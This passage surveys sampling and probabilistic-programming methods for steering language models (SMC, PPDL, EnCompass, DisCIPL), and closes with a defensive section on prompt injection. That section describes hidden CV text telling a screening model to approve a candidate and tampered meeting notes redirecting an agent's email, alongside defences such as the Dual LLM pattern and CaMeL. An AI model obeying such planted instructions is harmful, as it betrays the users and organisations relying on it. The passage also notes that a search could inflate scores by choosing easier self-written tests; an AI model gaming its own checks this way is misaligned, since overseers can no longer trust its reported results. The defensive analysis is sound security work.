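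With the same prompt and a limit of five letters per word, masking alone produced beginnings such as "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" that could not continue naturally without breaking the limit. With SMC, particles like this lost their weight, and the paper's example continues in ordinary short words about the Fed buying debt. LMQL could enforce the same limit in 2023, but it offered no way to sample from the resulting target distribution. The paper is a workshop abstract with a few demonstrations, so it provides little evidence about how well the method works in general.

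### Checks that are too slow for a mask

Masking the whole vocabulary at every step is feasible for a grammar, but not for a test that runs code or simulates a robot. Loula and colleagues therefore put fast conditions in the mask and slow ones in Φ, which the software evaluates only for the sampled token. Their library, GenLM Control, lets programmers write both kinds of condition in Python and works with LLaMPPL programs. Particles can also advance by more than one token at a time. For Python code, each step extends a particle by a full line, because a partial line cannot run.

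The team tested this on four tasks with ten particles each. In goal inference, the model reads a description of a task with toy blocks and writes the goal in a formal planning language. In molecular synthesis, it invents a drug-like molecule in a chemical notation. The other two tasks are Python problems in data science and database queries in SQL. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure drug-likeness for the molecules and accuracy for the rest:

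| Task and model | Slow check | Model alone | Mask | Importance sampling | SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, Llama 3.1 8B | Simulates the plan and compares the result with the goal | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.257 | 0.419 |
| Molecules, Llama 3.1 8B | Validates the unfinished molecule | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.404 | 0.577 |
| Data science, Llama 3 70B | Runs the finished statements on a test case | 0.213 | not used | 0.346 | 0.407 |
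| SQL, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Checks that columns belong to the queried tables | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.618 | 0.620 |

Most of the improvement came from the slow checks and from resampling. Correcting for the mask helped less. With the slow check in place, it raised the SQL score from 0.581 to 0.618 but made no significant difference to goal inference or molecules. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort formal languages less than ordinary prose. In three of the four tasks, SMC did at least as well as importance sampling with a tenth as many particles.

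The most striking claim is that small models with SMC beat models more than eight times their size on every task except SQL. Llama 3.1 70B with SMC also beat Codex-002, a 175-billion-parameter model trained for programming, on the data science problems. But in these comparisons the smaller model has ten particles and an outside program that detects its mistakes. In data science, this program runs the code on the same kind of test that later determines the score, although it checks only for errors, not for wrong results. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that such checks are useful, but the results depend on having one. The added time was modest, rarely more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

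Loula and colleagues also tested whether the gains come from a better approximation of the target. For each task they chose one problem of median difficulty, ran each method on it 100 times and estimated its output's KL divergence from the target. Uncorrected sampling from the mask was significantly further from the target in all four tasks. Resampling brought the output closer in goal inference and data science, where it also improved the scores. For molecules, it raised the score from 0.404 to 0.577 without significantly improving the approximation. The link is plausible, but the test covered only one problem per task, and the molecule result does not fit it well.

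A second test, covering all the problems, measured whether texts with more weight were better. With SMC, the correlation between a text's share of the weight and its score was about 0.8 in every task except data science, where it was 0.37. A program can therefore often use the weights as a rough measure of confidence.

### Testing only a few tokens

Splitting the conditions into fast and slow ones still requires checking the fast ones against the whole vocabulary. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) removes this requirement by applying rejection sampling to single tokens. The software draws a token and tests only that token. If it is illegal, the software removes it from the candidates and draws again. The first legal token has exactly the same distribution as it would with a full mask, and a good model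 usually produces one within a few draws.

The difficulty is that SMC needs Z, the total probability of the legal tokens, and the software no longer knows which tokens are legal. Fortunately, an estimate is enough if it is correct on average. To get one, the software continues drawing from the remaining tokens until it finds a legal token a second time, and then computes

estimate of Z = (1 − r) / (n + 1)

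where r is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first success, and n is the number it rejected altogether. Suppose the field must hold a number, and the model gives 0.7 to the illegal token "The" and 0.3 to legal tokens. There are only three possible runs:

| Draws | Probability | Estimate of Z |
|---|---|---|
| legal, legal | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 1 |
| legal, "The", legal | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
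| "The", legal, legal | 0.7 | 0.3/2 = 0.15 |

No single estimate equals 0.3, but their average is 0.09 × 1 + 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.3.

The team tested the method on the same kinds of SQL, molecule and planning tasks, and added JSON documents and text patterns too complex for a finite automaton. The middle column below samples from the masked distribution without weights, while the last uses SMC with five particles. Each cell gives the score and the average time in seconds:

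| Task | Model alone | Fast masking | With weights and SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 0.530 (0.79) | 0.569 (1.07) | 0.608 (5.33) |
| JSON | 0.683 (2.37) | 0.781 (3.78) | 0.903 (10.51) |
| Goal inference | 0.032 (1.07) | 0.18 (0.77) | 0.528 (2.62) |
| Molecules | 0.150 (0.52) | 0.568 (0.58) | 0.568 (1.52) |
| Text patterns | 0.570 (0.10) | 0.993 (0.13) | 0.990 (0.36) |

Full masking was fast enough to test only on the text patterns, where it took 6.91 seconds per text, about 50 times as long as the new method. The sampler typically tested two or three tokens per step. It slows down when the model strongly prefers illegal tokens.

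The weights made no difference for molecules and text patterns. In these tasks, the check accepts an unfinished text only if some legal ending exists, so masking alone always leaves a legal way to finish. Where the check can miss a coming violation, as with JSON, the particles improved accuracy considerably but made generation about three times slower.

### Proposals that look ahead

All of these methods still extend particles with a mask that doesn't account for how likely a legal ending is. The mask also doesn't account for how many tokens are left, so the length limit can cut a text off before it is complete. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for constraints that a finite automaton can express.

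Their first method, globally constrained decoding, works backwards from the length limit. For every state of the automaton and every number of remaining tokens, it records whether an accepting state is still reachable. The mask then allows only tokens that leave enough room to finish. This guarantees a legal text within the limit if one exists.

The second method also estimates the probability of a legal ending, which is the quantity c from the discussion of masking. Computing c for the language model itself is infeasible, so the team trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the language model. Because the hidden Markov model has a fixed number of states, software can combine it with the automaton and add up the probability of all legal endings for use in the proposal. If the imitation is poor, the sampler needs more particles, but the weights still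 correct it towards the same target.

On 1,000 function-calling problems with Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary masking with 16 particles produced invalid JSON in 4.6% of cases, while both new methods always produced valid JSON. The backward check barely increased the running time, from 1.83 milliseconds per token with ordinary masking to 1.86. The probabilistic version was 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained generation, depending on the size of the simple model.

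Comparing the methods at equal numbers of particles therefore flatters the probabilistic one. Even so, it reached 70.5% accuracy with 4 particles, and ordinary masking reached only 69.7% with 16. On SQL, the results depended on the number of particles:

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Mask with backward check | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
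| Probabilistic look-ahead | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With one particle, the look-ahead was the worst of the three because nothing corrected the simple model's errors. With eight, it was barely better than the backward check, which uses much less compute.

### Programs written by a model

In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the `step` function, choose the proposal and decide when to resample. In their system, DisCIPL, a large model called the planner reads the task and writes a LLaMPPL program. A small model, the follower, generates the text under that program's control. If the program crashes, the planner receives the error message and tries again. The planner also writes a `check` function that tests the finished text.

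For example, a task may require a sentence with "Glasgow" in a certain position. The program samples most of the words from the follower with `sample` and forces "Glasgow" into place with `observe`. If a particle's text so far is "The year begins" and "Glasgow" must come next, the follower gives that word a tiny probability, so the particle's weight drops sharply. Resampling then replaces the particle with one in which the name fits better.

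The planner was GPT-4o and the follower was Llama 3.2 1B, with 32 particles. The sentence and paragraph tasks came from COLLIE, a benchmark of constraints such as word positions and character counts. The team wrote a smaller set of puzzles, including poems, budgets and travel plans. The table shows the proportion of valid outputs:

| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower alone | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
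| GPT-4o alone | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| DisCIPL, rejection sampling | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| DisCIPL, importance sampling | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| DisCIPL, SMC | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| o1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

A one-billion-parameter model thus did much better on sentences than GPT-4o, which wrote its instructions. GPT-4o could write a program that counted characters even though it could not count them reliably itself. According to the abstract, DisCIPL sometimes outperforms o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2024, but o1 had the highest average in all three sets, by a wide margin on the puzzles.

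Enforcing the constraints also made the sentences less fluent. GPT-4o-mini rated their coherence at 5.7 out of 10 with SMC and 5.3 with importance sampling, compared with 7.7 for o1 and 9.0 for the follower without constraints. SMC was more coherent than importance sampling in all three sets, which is a reason to prefer it even where it produced slightly fewer valid sentences.

In a task where sentences had to include certain words, the share of valid sentences fell when the program used more than eight particles. The program resampled after every word. Required words were improbable in ordinary prose, so a particle that had just used one lost weight and often disappeared before the others had to use theirs. Resampling only after a required word would have avoided this, but GPT-4o kept writing word-by-word programs even after seeing an expert's solution. Experts' programs also did better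 than the planner's on the puzzles.

### Grammar practice for language learners

*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to chatbots for learners of English. Such a chatbot should use the construction a student is practising, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing". Large models usually do this when asked, but models small enough to run on a phone often don't.

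The team used GenLM Control to write a two-part potential for each construction. The first part is a test that takes little compute. It runs at every step and favours unfinished sentences that contain a promising cue, such as the word "enjoy". The second part is a full grammatical analysis, which runs once on the finished text and confirms that the right verb form follows the cue. The software returns the particle with the highest weight.

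The first experiment covered five constructions, each across five conversation topics. With detailed prompts, the smallest model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2, used the construction in 58% of its replies with one particle and in 98% with eight. The best earlier result was 96%, from a prompted 70-billion-parameter model with an added validation step. When the team also restricted the vocabulary to about 3,400 words that beginners know, the small model still reached 94% with eight particles.

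A task with a 58% success rate is fairly easy for this method. If attempts were independent, eight would all fail only about once in a thousand times, so rejection sampling should also do well. In practice, failures tend to cluster in the harder cases. McCurdy and colleagues included rejection sampling as a baseline and report similar trends in that comparison. Steering should have a larger advantage when several constructions must appear together. For Llama 3.1 8B with up to six constructions in one reply, average coverage rose from 49% with one particle to 78% with 32. The best earlier method, which steered the same model with trained classifiers, reached 69%.

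A planner, GPT-5.4, wrote the potentials for these combinations, as in DisCIPL. The team then corrected common coding errors with a script and revised the potentials for eight constructions by hand. In a third experiment, the planner wrote potentials for all 1,222 skills in a standard list of English grammar, and all but four were usable. Llama 3.1 8B with 16 particles then produced the intended construction in 89% of cases at the easiest level and 75% at the hardest. GPT-5.4 reached 95% and 96% when it wrote the replies itself, so the small model is mainly useful where cost or privacy rules out the large one.

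A language model judged whether each construction was present, and human raters broadly agreed with its verdicts on a sample of 99 replies. No learners used the system. The system could also be too slow for learners, since Llama 3.1 8B with 32 particles wrote 60 words per minute and learners read 70 to 90.

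## Pipelines of model calls as probabilistic programs

A particle can also be a run of a whole pipeline, including its model calls, tool results and branches. An early mistake in the run affects every later call, because the output of one call becomes part of the input to the next. To weight whole runs, the software has to treat the pipeline as a single probability distribution. This idea predates LLaMPPL by a year.

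### Language model cascades

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, described chained model calls as a probabilistic program whose random variables are strings, and called such a program a cascade. The word now often refers instead to a system that passes a query to the next model if the current model's confidence in its answer is too low, as in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025).

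One of the simplest cascades has a question Q, a thought T and an answer A. The program samples a thought after the question and then an answer after both, so

P(T, A | Q) = P(T | Q) × P(A | Q, T)

The probability of an answer is the sum of this product over all possible thoughts, and no program can list them all. A program can instead estimate the probability by sampling many runs and taking the fraction that return that answer. Majority voting, which runs the same prompt several times and returns the most common answer, can therefore be seen as estimating the most probable answer.

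A cascade can also include a verifier, a further call that judges the reasoning, and condition on the verdict "correct". Suppose that a shirt costs £20 after a 20% discount and the model must find the original price. It has two ways of thinking about this:

| Thought | Answer | P(thought) | P("correct") | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 20% to 20 | £24 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 25% |
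| Divide 20 by 0.8 | £25 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 75% |

The wrong answer is more probable without the verifier. Conditioning on the verifier's approval makes the right answer three times as probable as the wrong one, although no call has changed.

The position paper reports one small experiment, in which Google's 137-billion-parameter model LaMDA played both sides of Twenty Questions. One side was given a concept and answered yes or no, and the other had ten questions to find it. The program abandoned any run in which the guesser wrote something other than a question. LaMDA found 11 of the 40 concepts (27.5%, though the paper reports 29%), including "apple" and "love" but not "perspicacious". Dohan and colleagues tested only rejection sampling and named efficient inference as the main technical obstacle.

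### The rules of PPDL

PDL is a prompt language from IBM whose programs are lists of prompts, model calls, pieces of code and loops. It adds every prompt and reply to a running context, which is the default input to the next model call. *PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) turns PDL into a probabilistic language by adding one statement, `factor`, which raises or lowers the weight of the current run.

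PPDL has an operational semantics. The state of a run contains the program's variables, and two of them matter here. The context c is the list of messages so far, and the score s is a number that starts at zero. In simplified notation, the rules for a model call and a factor are:

```
(call model m on input i,  c, s)  →  (text v,      c, s)
                      with probability P(v | i) under m

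(factor w,                 c, s)  →  (empty text,  c, s + w)
```

A model call returns a random text and does not change the score. The code block containing the call then parses the text and appends it to the context. A factor adds w to the score without itself calling a model, and the program continues.

The score is a logarithm, so a run with score s has weight exp(s). Adding 0 leaves the weight unchanged, adding −0.69 halves it, and adding minus infinity makes it zero, like a failed `condition` in LLaMPPL. To turn N runs into a distribution over outputs, PPDL adds up the weights of the runs that returned the same value v and divides by the total:

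P(v) = (sum of exp(sᵢ) over runs that returned v) / (sum of exp(sᵢ) over all N runs)

Mandel and colleagues define the meaning of a program as the limit of this expression as N goes to infinity. In that limit, each possible run counts in proportion to its probability multiplied by its weight. The programmer specifies this target with prompts and factors, and a real execution approximates it with a few particles.

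The number in a factor can come from ordinary code or from a language model. In the second case, PPDL asks a judge model whether some text meets a requirement and reads the probabilities of "true" and "false":

w = log( P(true) / (P(true) + P(false)) )

This needs a model that exposes its log-probabilities. Like other rescaled percentages, the factor does not reflect how likely the judge was to write something else.

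### One program and three ways to run it

The paper's running example asks Llama 4 Maverick for a Python function that computes the nth centred hexagonal number. These numbers count the dots in a hexagon built in rings around a central dot (1, 7, 19, 37 and so on), and the formula is 1 + 3n(n − 1). The prompt includes a test, according to which the tenth number is 271. In simplified notation, the program is:

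```
plan = model("Write a plan in English for this problem ...")
factor( judge: is the plan correct? )
code = model("Write a Python function that follows the plan")
factor( penalty for errors and warnings in the code )
return code
```

The second factor uses a linter, a tool that looks for suspicious code without running it. With five particles, the program returned three different functions:

| Formula in the returned function | Runs | Majority voting | Importance sampling |
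|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3n(n + 1) | 3 | 60% | 0.005% |
| 1 + 3n(n − 1), the correct one | 1 | 20% | 99.988% |
| 1 + 6(n(n + 1))/2 | 1 | 20% | 0.007% |

Majority voting ignores the scores, so it returns a wrong function. Importance sampling uses the scores and returns the correct one, even though only one run in five found it. The two wrong formulas are algebraically the same, and both give 331 for the tenth number. Four of the five runs therefore produced the same wrong function, but PPDL lists the two formulas separately because it compares outputs as text.

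SMC runs the same program but pauses every particle at each factor to resample. In another execution that the paper traces, the judge gave two of five plans scores near zero and the others −10.75, −15.99 and −18.75. Resampling made three copies of one high-scoring plan and two of the other, and all five particles then produced correct code.

These three executions differ only in a setting. In ordinary Python, importance sampling needs a loop around the whole pipeline, while SMC needs a separate loop for each stage, with resampling in between, so moving a factor would mean restructuring the code. PPDL also runs the particles in parallel, although under SMC the faster particles must wait at each factor for the slowest.

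In both published traces, the linter reduced every particle's score by 0.69, which halved all the weights. Normalisation cancelled this change, so the normalised weights depended only on the judge's opinion of the plan. Running each function on n = 10 and comparing the result with 271 would have been a more direct check, and would have eliminated every wrong function. PPDL allows such a test, with a factor of minus infinity for a failure.

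### Results on five benchmarks

Mandel and colleagues tested six open models on five benchmarks, with five particles, at most 500 problems per benchmark and three repetitions. GSM8k and Math500 contain mathematics problems, MBPP and LiveCodeBench ask for Python programs, and Fever asks whether a claim is true after a search on Wikipedia. In every program, the model that did the task also judged the results. These are some of the scores, as percentages of correct answers:

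| Benchmark and model | Single run | Majority voting | Importance sampling | SMC | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k, Granite 4 Small | 83.8 | 90.4 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 96.1 |
| GSM8k, Llama 4 Maverick | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| Math500, Granite 4 Small | 60.7 | 62.1 | 64.0 | 65.5 | 75.7 |
| MBPP, Granite 4 Small | 69.7 | 69.7 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-120b | 30.3 | 19.5 | 36.1 | 35.8 | 48.2 |
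| LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b | 20.8 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 40.2 |
| Fever, gpt-oss-20b | 79.9 | 81.3 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 90.6 |

Importance sampling was the best of the three methods in more than half of the thirty combinations of model and benchmark, majority voting in about a quarter, and SMC in most of the rest. The median improvement from importance sampling over a single run was between one and two points, using five times as many runs, so the large gains in the table are not typical. The two largest gains were for Granite 4 Small, which IBM develops, according to the paper's disclosure of interests.

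Majority voting did not improve Granite's score on MBPP, while importance sampling raised it by almost 11 points. This is unsurprising because two correct programs rarely have identical text, so there is often no majority.

The losses on LiveCodeBench are more serious. At least one of gpt-oss-20b's five programs was correct for 40.2% of the problems, and choosing one of the five at random would have solved about 20.8%. Importance sampling solved only 8.0%, so using the factors was worse than choosing at random. The paper does not explain why. The benchmark program may have contributed, because it returns an empty string when it cannot find any code in the model's reply. All empty outputs are identical, so PPDL adds their weights together, but it weights correct programs separately if they differ even in a variable name. Two failures can therefore outweigh three different correct programs.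 This could also explain why majority voting lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by almost 11 points.

### Repairing proofs in Rocq

A judge is much more reliable when it is a proof checker. Rocq (formerly Coq) is a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. Mandel and colleagues wrote an agent that asks gpt-oss-120b for a proof, has Rocq check it, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. They ran it on 244 problems from MiniF2F, which range from simple school algebra to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem had a budget of one million tokens, however many particles shared it. The table gives the average number of problems solved over three repetitions:

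| Particles | Importance sampling | SMC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7 | – |
| 5 | 82.7 | 84.7 |
| 10 | 84.3 | 91.3 |
| 20 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| 40 | 87.7 | 95.0 |

Running 40 independent attempts instead of one accounts for 15 problems of the rise from 72.7 to 95.0, and resampling accounts for about 7 more. Each of the 40 particles gets at most 9 rounds to repair its proof before the tokens run out, compared with up to 74 for a single particle, so starting again was evidently more useful than repairing the same proof dozens of times.

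Resampling should help by copying the most promising unfinished proofs, but the published program gives it little information for choosing them. The program subtracts 1 from the score after every failed attempt, whether Rocq found one error or ten. SMC resamples at every factor, so the particles it compares have all just failed once. They therefore have equal weights, and SMC would copy them at random. The main text, however, describes a score based on the number of errors. The experiments may have used a finer score than the published program does, or the advantage may have another cause.

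The output probabilities hardly matter in this study, because the agent stops all particles as soon as one finds a proof that Rocq accepts, and that proof is valid whatever the particle's weight.

### What the output probabilities mean

Mandel and colleagues present the output distribution as a way to show users how uncertain an answer is. If the 99.988% in the hexagonal example were a calibrated confidence, about one in 8,000 answers with that probability would be wrong. This error rate does not follow from PPDL's rules, and the evaluation measures accuracy without checking whether the probabilities match it.

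One problem is the scale of the factors, which the programmer chooses. Suppose that two runs return different programs, one with no linter warnings and one with three, and that the penalty for each warning is the only factor:

| Penalty per warning | Probability of the program with no warnings | Probability of the program with three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 43% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

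The evidence is the same in every row. A reader who sees only the final percentages cannot tell whether they result from strong evidence or a large penalty. The benchmark programs contain several such choices. Some give a failed run a factor of −100, which multiplies its weight by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This effectively removes the run unless all the others fail too.

Normalisation causes a related problem because it makes the probabilities sum to 1 over only the outputs that the particles produced. If all five particles are wrong, their answers still have a total probability of 1. If there is only one particle, its output always has probability 1.

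The choice of sampler also changes the probabilities. In the importance sampling run that the paper traces, two of the five functions are correct, and each of those two has a probability of about 50%. With SMC, all five are correct and each has a probability of 20%. Resampling had already copied the runs the judge preferred, so good runs no longer had higher weights.

The judge also adds errors of its own. When the same model writes and judges a plan, a misconception that caused a mistake in the plan may also lead the model to approve it. The programs for MBPP and LiveCodeBench use the same model to score the plan and then the code, and add the two scores as though they were independent evidence, so one misconception can count twice.

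The hexagonal traces show that a judge can be erratic even when its probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. In one execution, a plan stated the wrong formula 3n(n + 1) + 1, and the judge gave it a probability of almost 1 of being correct, the highest of the five plans. In the other, the judge gave a probability of about 1 in 47,000 to a plan with the same formula multiplied out, 3n² + 3n + 1. The paper prints only a sentence from each plan, so the rest of the approved plan may have corrected the formula, and the function written from that plan was correct. Even so, a probability of 0.999999999 from a judge is not evidence that it is wrong only once in a billion cases.

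Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the method's results is limited by the information in the factors, and they plan to calibrate the factors so that several constraints have appropriate relative weights. A programmer could test the final percentages by running a program on problems with known answers and checking how often outputs rated at 90% are correct. The result would apply only to similar problems run with the same models, factors, sampler and number of particles.

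### EnCompass: searching for the best run

If the percentages are hard to interpret, a program could ignore them and search only for the run with the highest score. *EnCompass* (Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. The programmer writes the pipeline as if every model call returned a good result, and the software searches for a run in which every call does. Computer scientists call this angelic nondeterminism, an idea that goes back to the 1960s.

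EnCompass is a Python library with two main statements:

- `branchpoint()` saves the current state of the program, so that execution can continue from there more than once.
- `record_score()` records a number that tells the search how well the run is going. The last score usually serves as the run's final grade.

Familiar methods then become different searches over the same program. One branchpoint at the start gives best-of-N sampling, which runs the whole pipeline N times and keeps the best result. With a branchpoint before every step, the software can try each step N times and continue from the best attempt. Beam search lies between these two. With a width of two and three attempts per state, it keeps two partial runs, continues each in three ways and keeps the best two of the six. Majority voting scores each run by how many other runs gave the same answer.

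Beam search only compares scores, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't affect its result, whereas in PPDL it would change every probability. But EnCompass returns only the output of the best run it finds, without reporting how probable that output was or how many other runs produced different outputs. A single run with a mistakenly high score determines what it returns.

In their main case study, Li and colleagues built an agent that translates Java programs into Python, file by file and method by method. Adding a flexible search took 75 new lines with EnCompass and 423 in ordinary Python, where the programmer had to split the pipeline into numbered states and store every variable in a table. On a 622-line program, beam search over both files and methods did best. Its lead over beam search on files alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2), but it significantly outperformed the other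 methods. According to MIT News' *Helping AI agents search to get the best results*, this search raised accuracy by 15 to 40 percent across five programs, using 16 times as many model calls as the agent without search.

The agent measures that "accuracy" with its own tests. The language model writes test inputs and code to run both versions, and the score is the share of inputs on which the Java and Python outputs match. The team put branchpoints before all five kinds of model call, including those that write the tests, so the search can raise the score by finding either a better translation or easier tests. The published figures don't separate these two effects.

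In a smaller study, the team added branchpoints to Reflexion, an agent that writes code, reads feedback and tries again. As with the Rocq proofs, extra sampling improved results on hard programming problems more than extra rounds of revision did.

The approach suits pipelines in which a program fixes the steps. Li and colleagues do not intend it for agents that choose every action themselves, because a search can already explore those choices without changing how a program executes.

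Running a pipeline several times also requires that its actions can be repeated without harm. EnCompass can copy a program's variables but not the files the program has changed, so the translation agent had to save each branch of the search in Git, a version control system. PPDL's semantics assumes that code and expressions have no side effects. Repeating a Wikipedia search for each of five particles is harmless, but a pipeline that sends an email or makes a payment would do so once per particle.

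### New programs from stored probabilities

PPDL and EnCompass treat the text from a model call as a single unit, and must call the model again to get a different text. As it generates text, the model computes a probability for every possible token at each step, and these probabilities are usually discarded. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) keeps them and uses them to produce variants of a finished program without calling the model again.

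Their example is a request for a function that adds the smallest positive even number and the smallest prime. The model writes `return 0 + 2`, which is wrong because zero is not positive. The method turns selected tokens, mainly digits and operators, into random variables. It draws each one from the model's probabilities at that position, rescaled over the permitted alternatives. Suppose the model gave "0" a probability of 0.5, "2" 0.4 and "4" 0.1 for the first digit. If only this digit may change and the software excludes the original program, it draws "2" 80% of the time and gets the correct `return 2 + 2`.

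Changing a token leaves the later tokens as they were, even though the model chose them based on the original. If a program contains `price = 40` and later `half = 20`, changing the 4 to a 6 raises `price` to 60 but leaves `half` at 20. Garg and colleagues prove that their samples converge to the model's own distribution over programs if later tokens do not depend on the ones that change. This assumption is often false in code, so the theorem describes an ideal case, and the practical value of the variants has to be tested experimentally.

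The team tested Qwen2.5 models on GSM8k, on CRUXEval (finding an input that makes a function return a given output) and on Plot2Code (writing code that reproduces a chart). For CRUXEval, the software could change other tokens too. For example, it could replace the second comma in [1,2,3] with a closing bracket and obtain [1,2]. The table compares one generation with one generation plus five variants, and with five full generations:

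| Benchmark and model | One generation | One generation and five variants | Five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k, 0.5B | 24.9 | 28.5 | 42.5 |
| GSM8k, 7B | 82.7 | 84.8 | 91.2 |
| CRUXEval, 0.5B | 30.9 | 37.4 | 46.1 |
| CRUXEval, 7B | 57.1 | 60.6 | 73.4 |

A variant helps much less than a new generation, but adding 20 variants to each generation barely changed the running time. On GSM8k, eight generations with variants did as well as 20 without.

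These scores use pass@k, a generous measure that counts a problem as solved if any candidate is correct, so additional candidates can never lower the score. A user without a reliable way to recognise the right candidate would gain less, and might do worse than with the original program, as gpt-oss-20b did when PPDL's factors were used to choose among its answers.

The choice of tokens is also limited. A digit or a plus sign is usually a single token, so its alternatives have known probabilities. A variable name may span several tokens and have many possible spellings, so computing its exact probability is generally intractable. The variants can therefore correct a wrong number or operator but not a wrong plan.

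## Tracking where data came from while an agent runs

An agent that handles email reads messages from strangers, and the model receives them in the same stream of tokens as the user's instructions. A grammar can ensure that the agent's tool request parses, and a factor can lower the weight of a run that went wrong, but neither tracks who wrote the text that led to the request.

### Prompt injection

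Prompt injection is text that an agent was only meant to read but obeys as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements. If the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the model may do so.

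The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page. Parameterised queries fully prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they compute each next token from all the tokens so far. Special tokens can mark where untrusted text begins, but the model processes them as part of the same input. David C argues that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable, and that developers should limit what a manipulated model can do.

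Many defences work on the text itself. Developers can block suspicious phrases, use a second model to detect attacks, mark the untrusted passages, or train the main model to ignore instructions in them. These defences make attacks less likely to succeed, but there are endless ways to phrase an instruction, and an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through. For this reason, Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. Asking the user to approve every action is not a good substitute, because people soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

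A guarantee has to come from the software around the model. An interpreter can record where a sentence came from and block certain uses of it, even though it cannot determine whether the sentence is malicious.

### A planner and a reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed giving the two jobs of an assistant to separate models. The planner takes instructions from the user and can request tools, but it never reads untrusted data. The reader processes untrusted data but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them. A request to summarise the latest email runs as follows:

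1. The planner asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and tells the planner only this name.
2. The planner asks the reader to summarise `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email into the reader's prompt and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
3. The planner asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can affect the summary, but it never reaches the planner, the model that chooses the tools. Willison allows one exception. When the reader picks from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them before showing it to the planner.

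The split protects the steps of the plan but not the data that pass through them. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and the reader has to extract Bob's address from the meeting notes. If an attacker has changed the notes, every step still runs as planned, but the document goes to the wrong person. According to Willison's later post, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in his design.

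The planner must also be able to write its plan without seeing the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. Forwarding the three latest emails is data independent, but completing today's items on a to-do list isn't, because the items determine which tools the agent needs. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper that accepts this kind of restriction and recommends designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

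### CaMeL: checking sources before each tool call

The DeepMind researchers' own system, CaMeL (2025), keeps the two models but has the planner write its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him of a meeting, the program looks roughly like this:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", email)
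send_email(subject   = "Meeting tomorrow",
           body      = "Remember our meeting tomorrow",
           recipient = address)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records which variables derive from which others. The email came from outside, and `address` derives from the email, so both count as untrusted. The subject and body come from the planner's code, which depends only on the user's request. Before calling `send_email`, the interpreter applies that tool's policy, which might require a trusted recipient. If the user doesn't already trust the address, the interpreter can ask for approval. The marks on a variable, which CaMeL calls capabilities, can also list who may read its contents.

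This check would have caught the changed address in the meeting notes. No wording in the notes can override it, because the interpreter checks the address's origin rather than its text. The division of labour also helps privacy, since a small model on the user's own machine can read the emails while a larger model elsewhere writes the plan without seeing them.

Someone still has to write and maintain the policies, and strict policies produce many requests for approval. The CaMeL paper says, in a passage Willison quotes, that prompt injection is not fully solved. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies the choice of Python as another weakness. Features such as exceptions, which can make a program jump to a different place, make it hard to determine in advance where data can flow. It recommends using a language designed for security instead.

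Also, only Python code fully defines CaMeL's tracking rules, which makes them hard to audit. Later work found gaps in the tracking of earlier systems. Ruling out such gaps requires a precise statement of how marks spread and a proof that the rules miss nothing.

### Labels and FIDES

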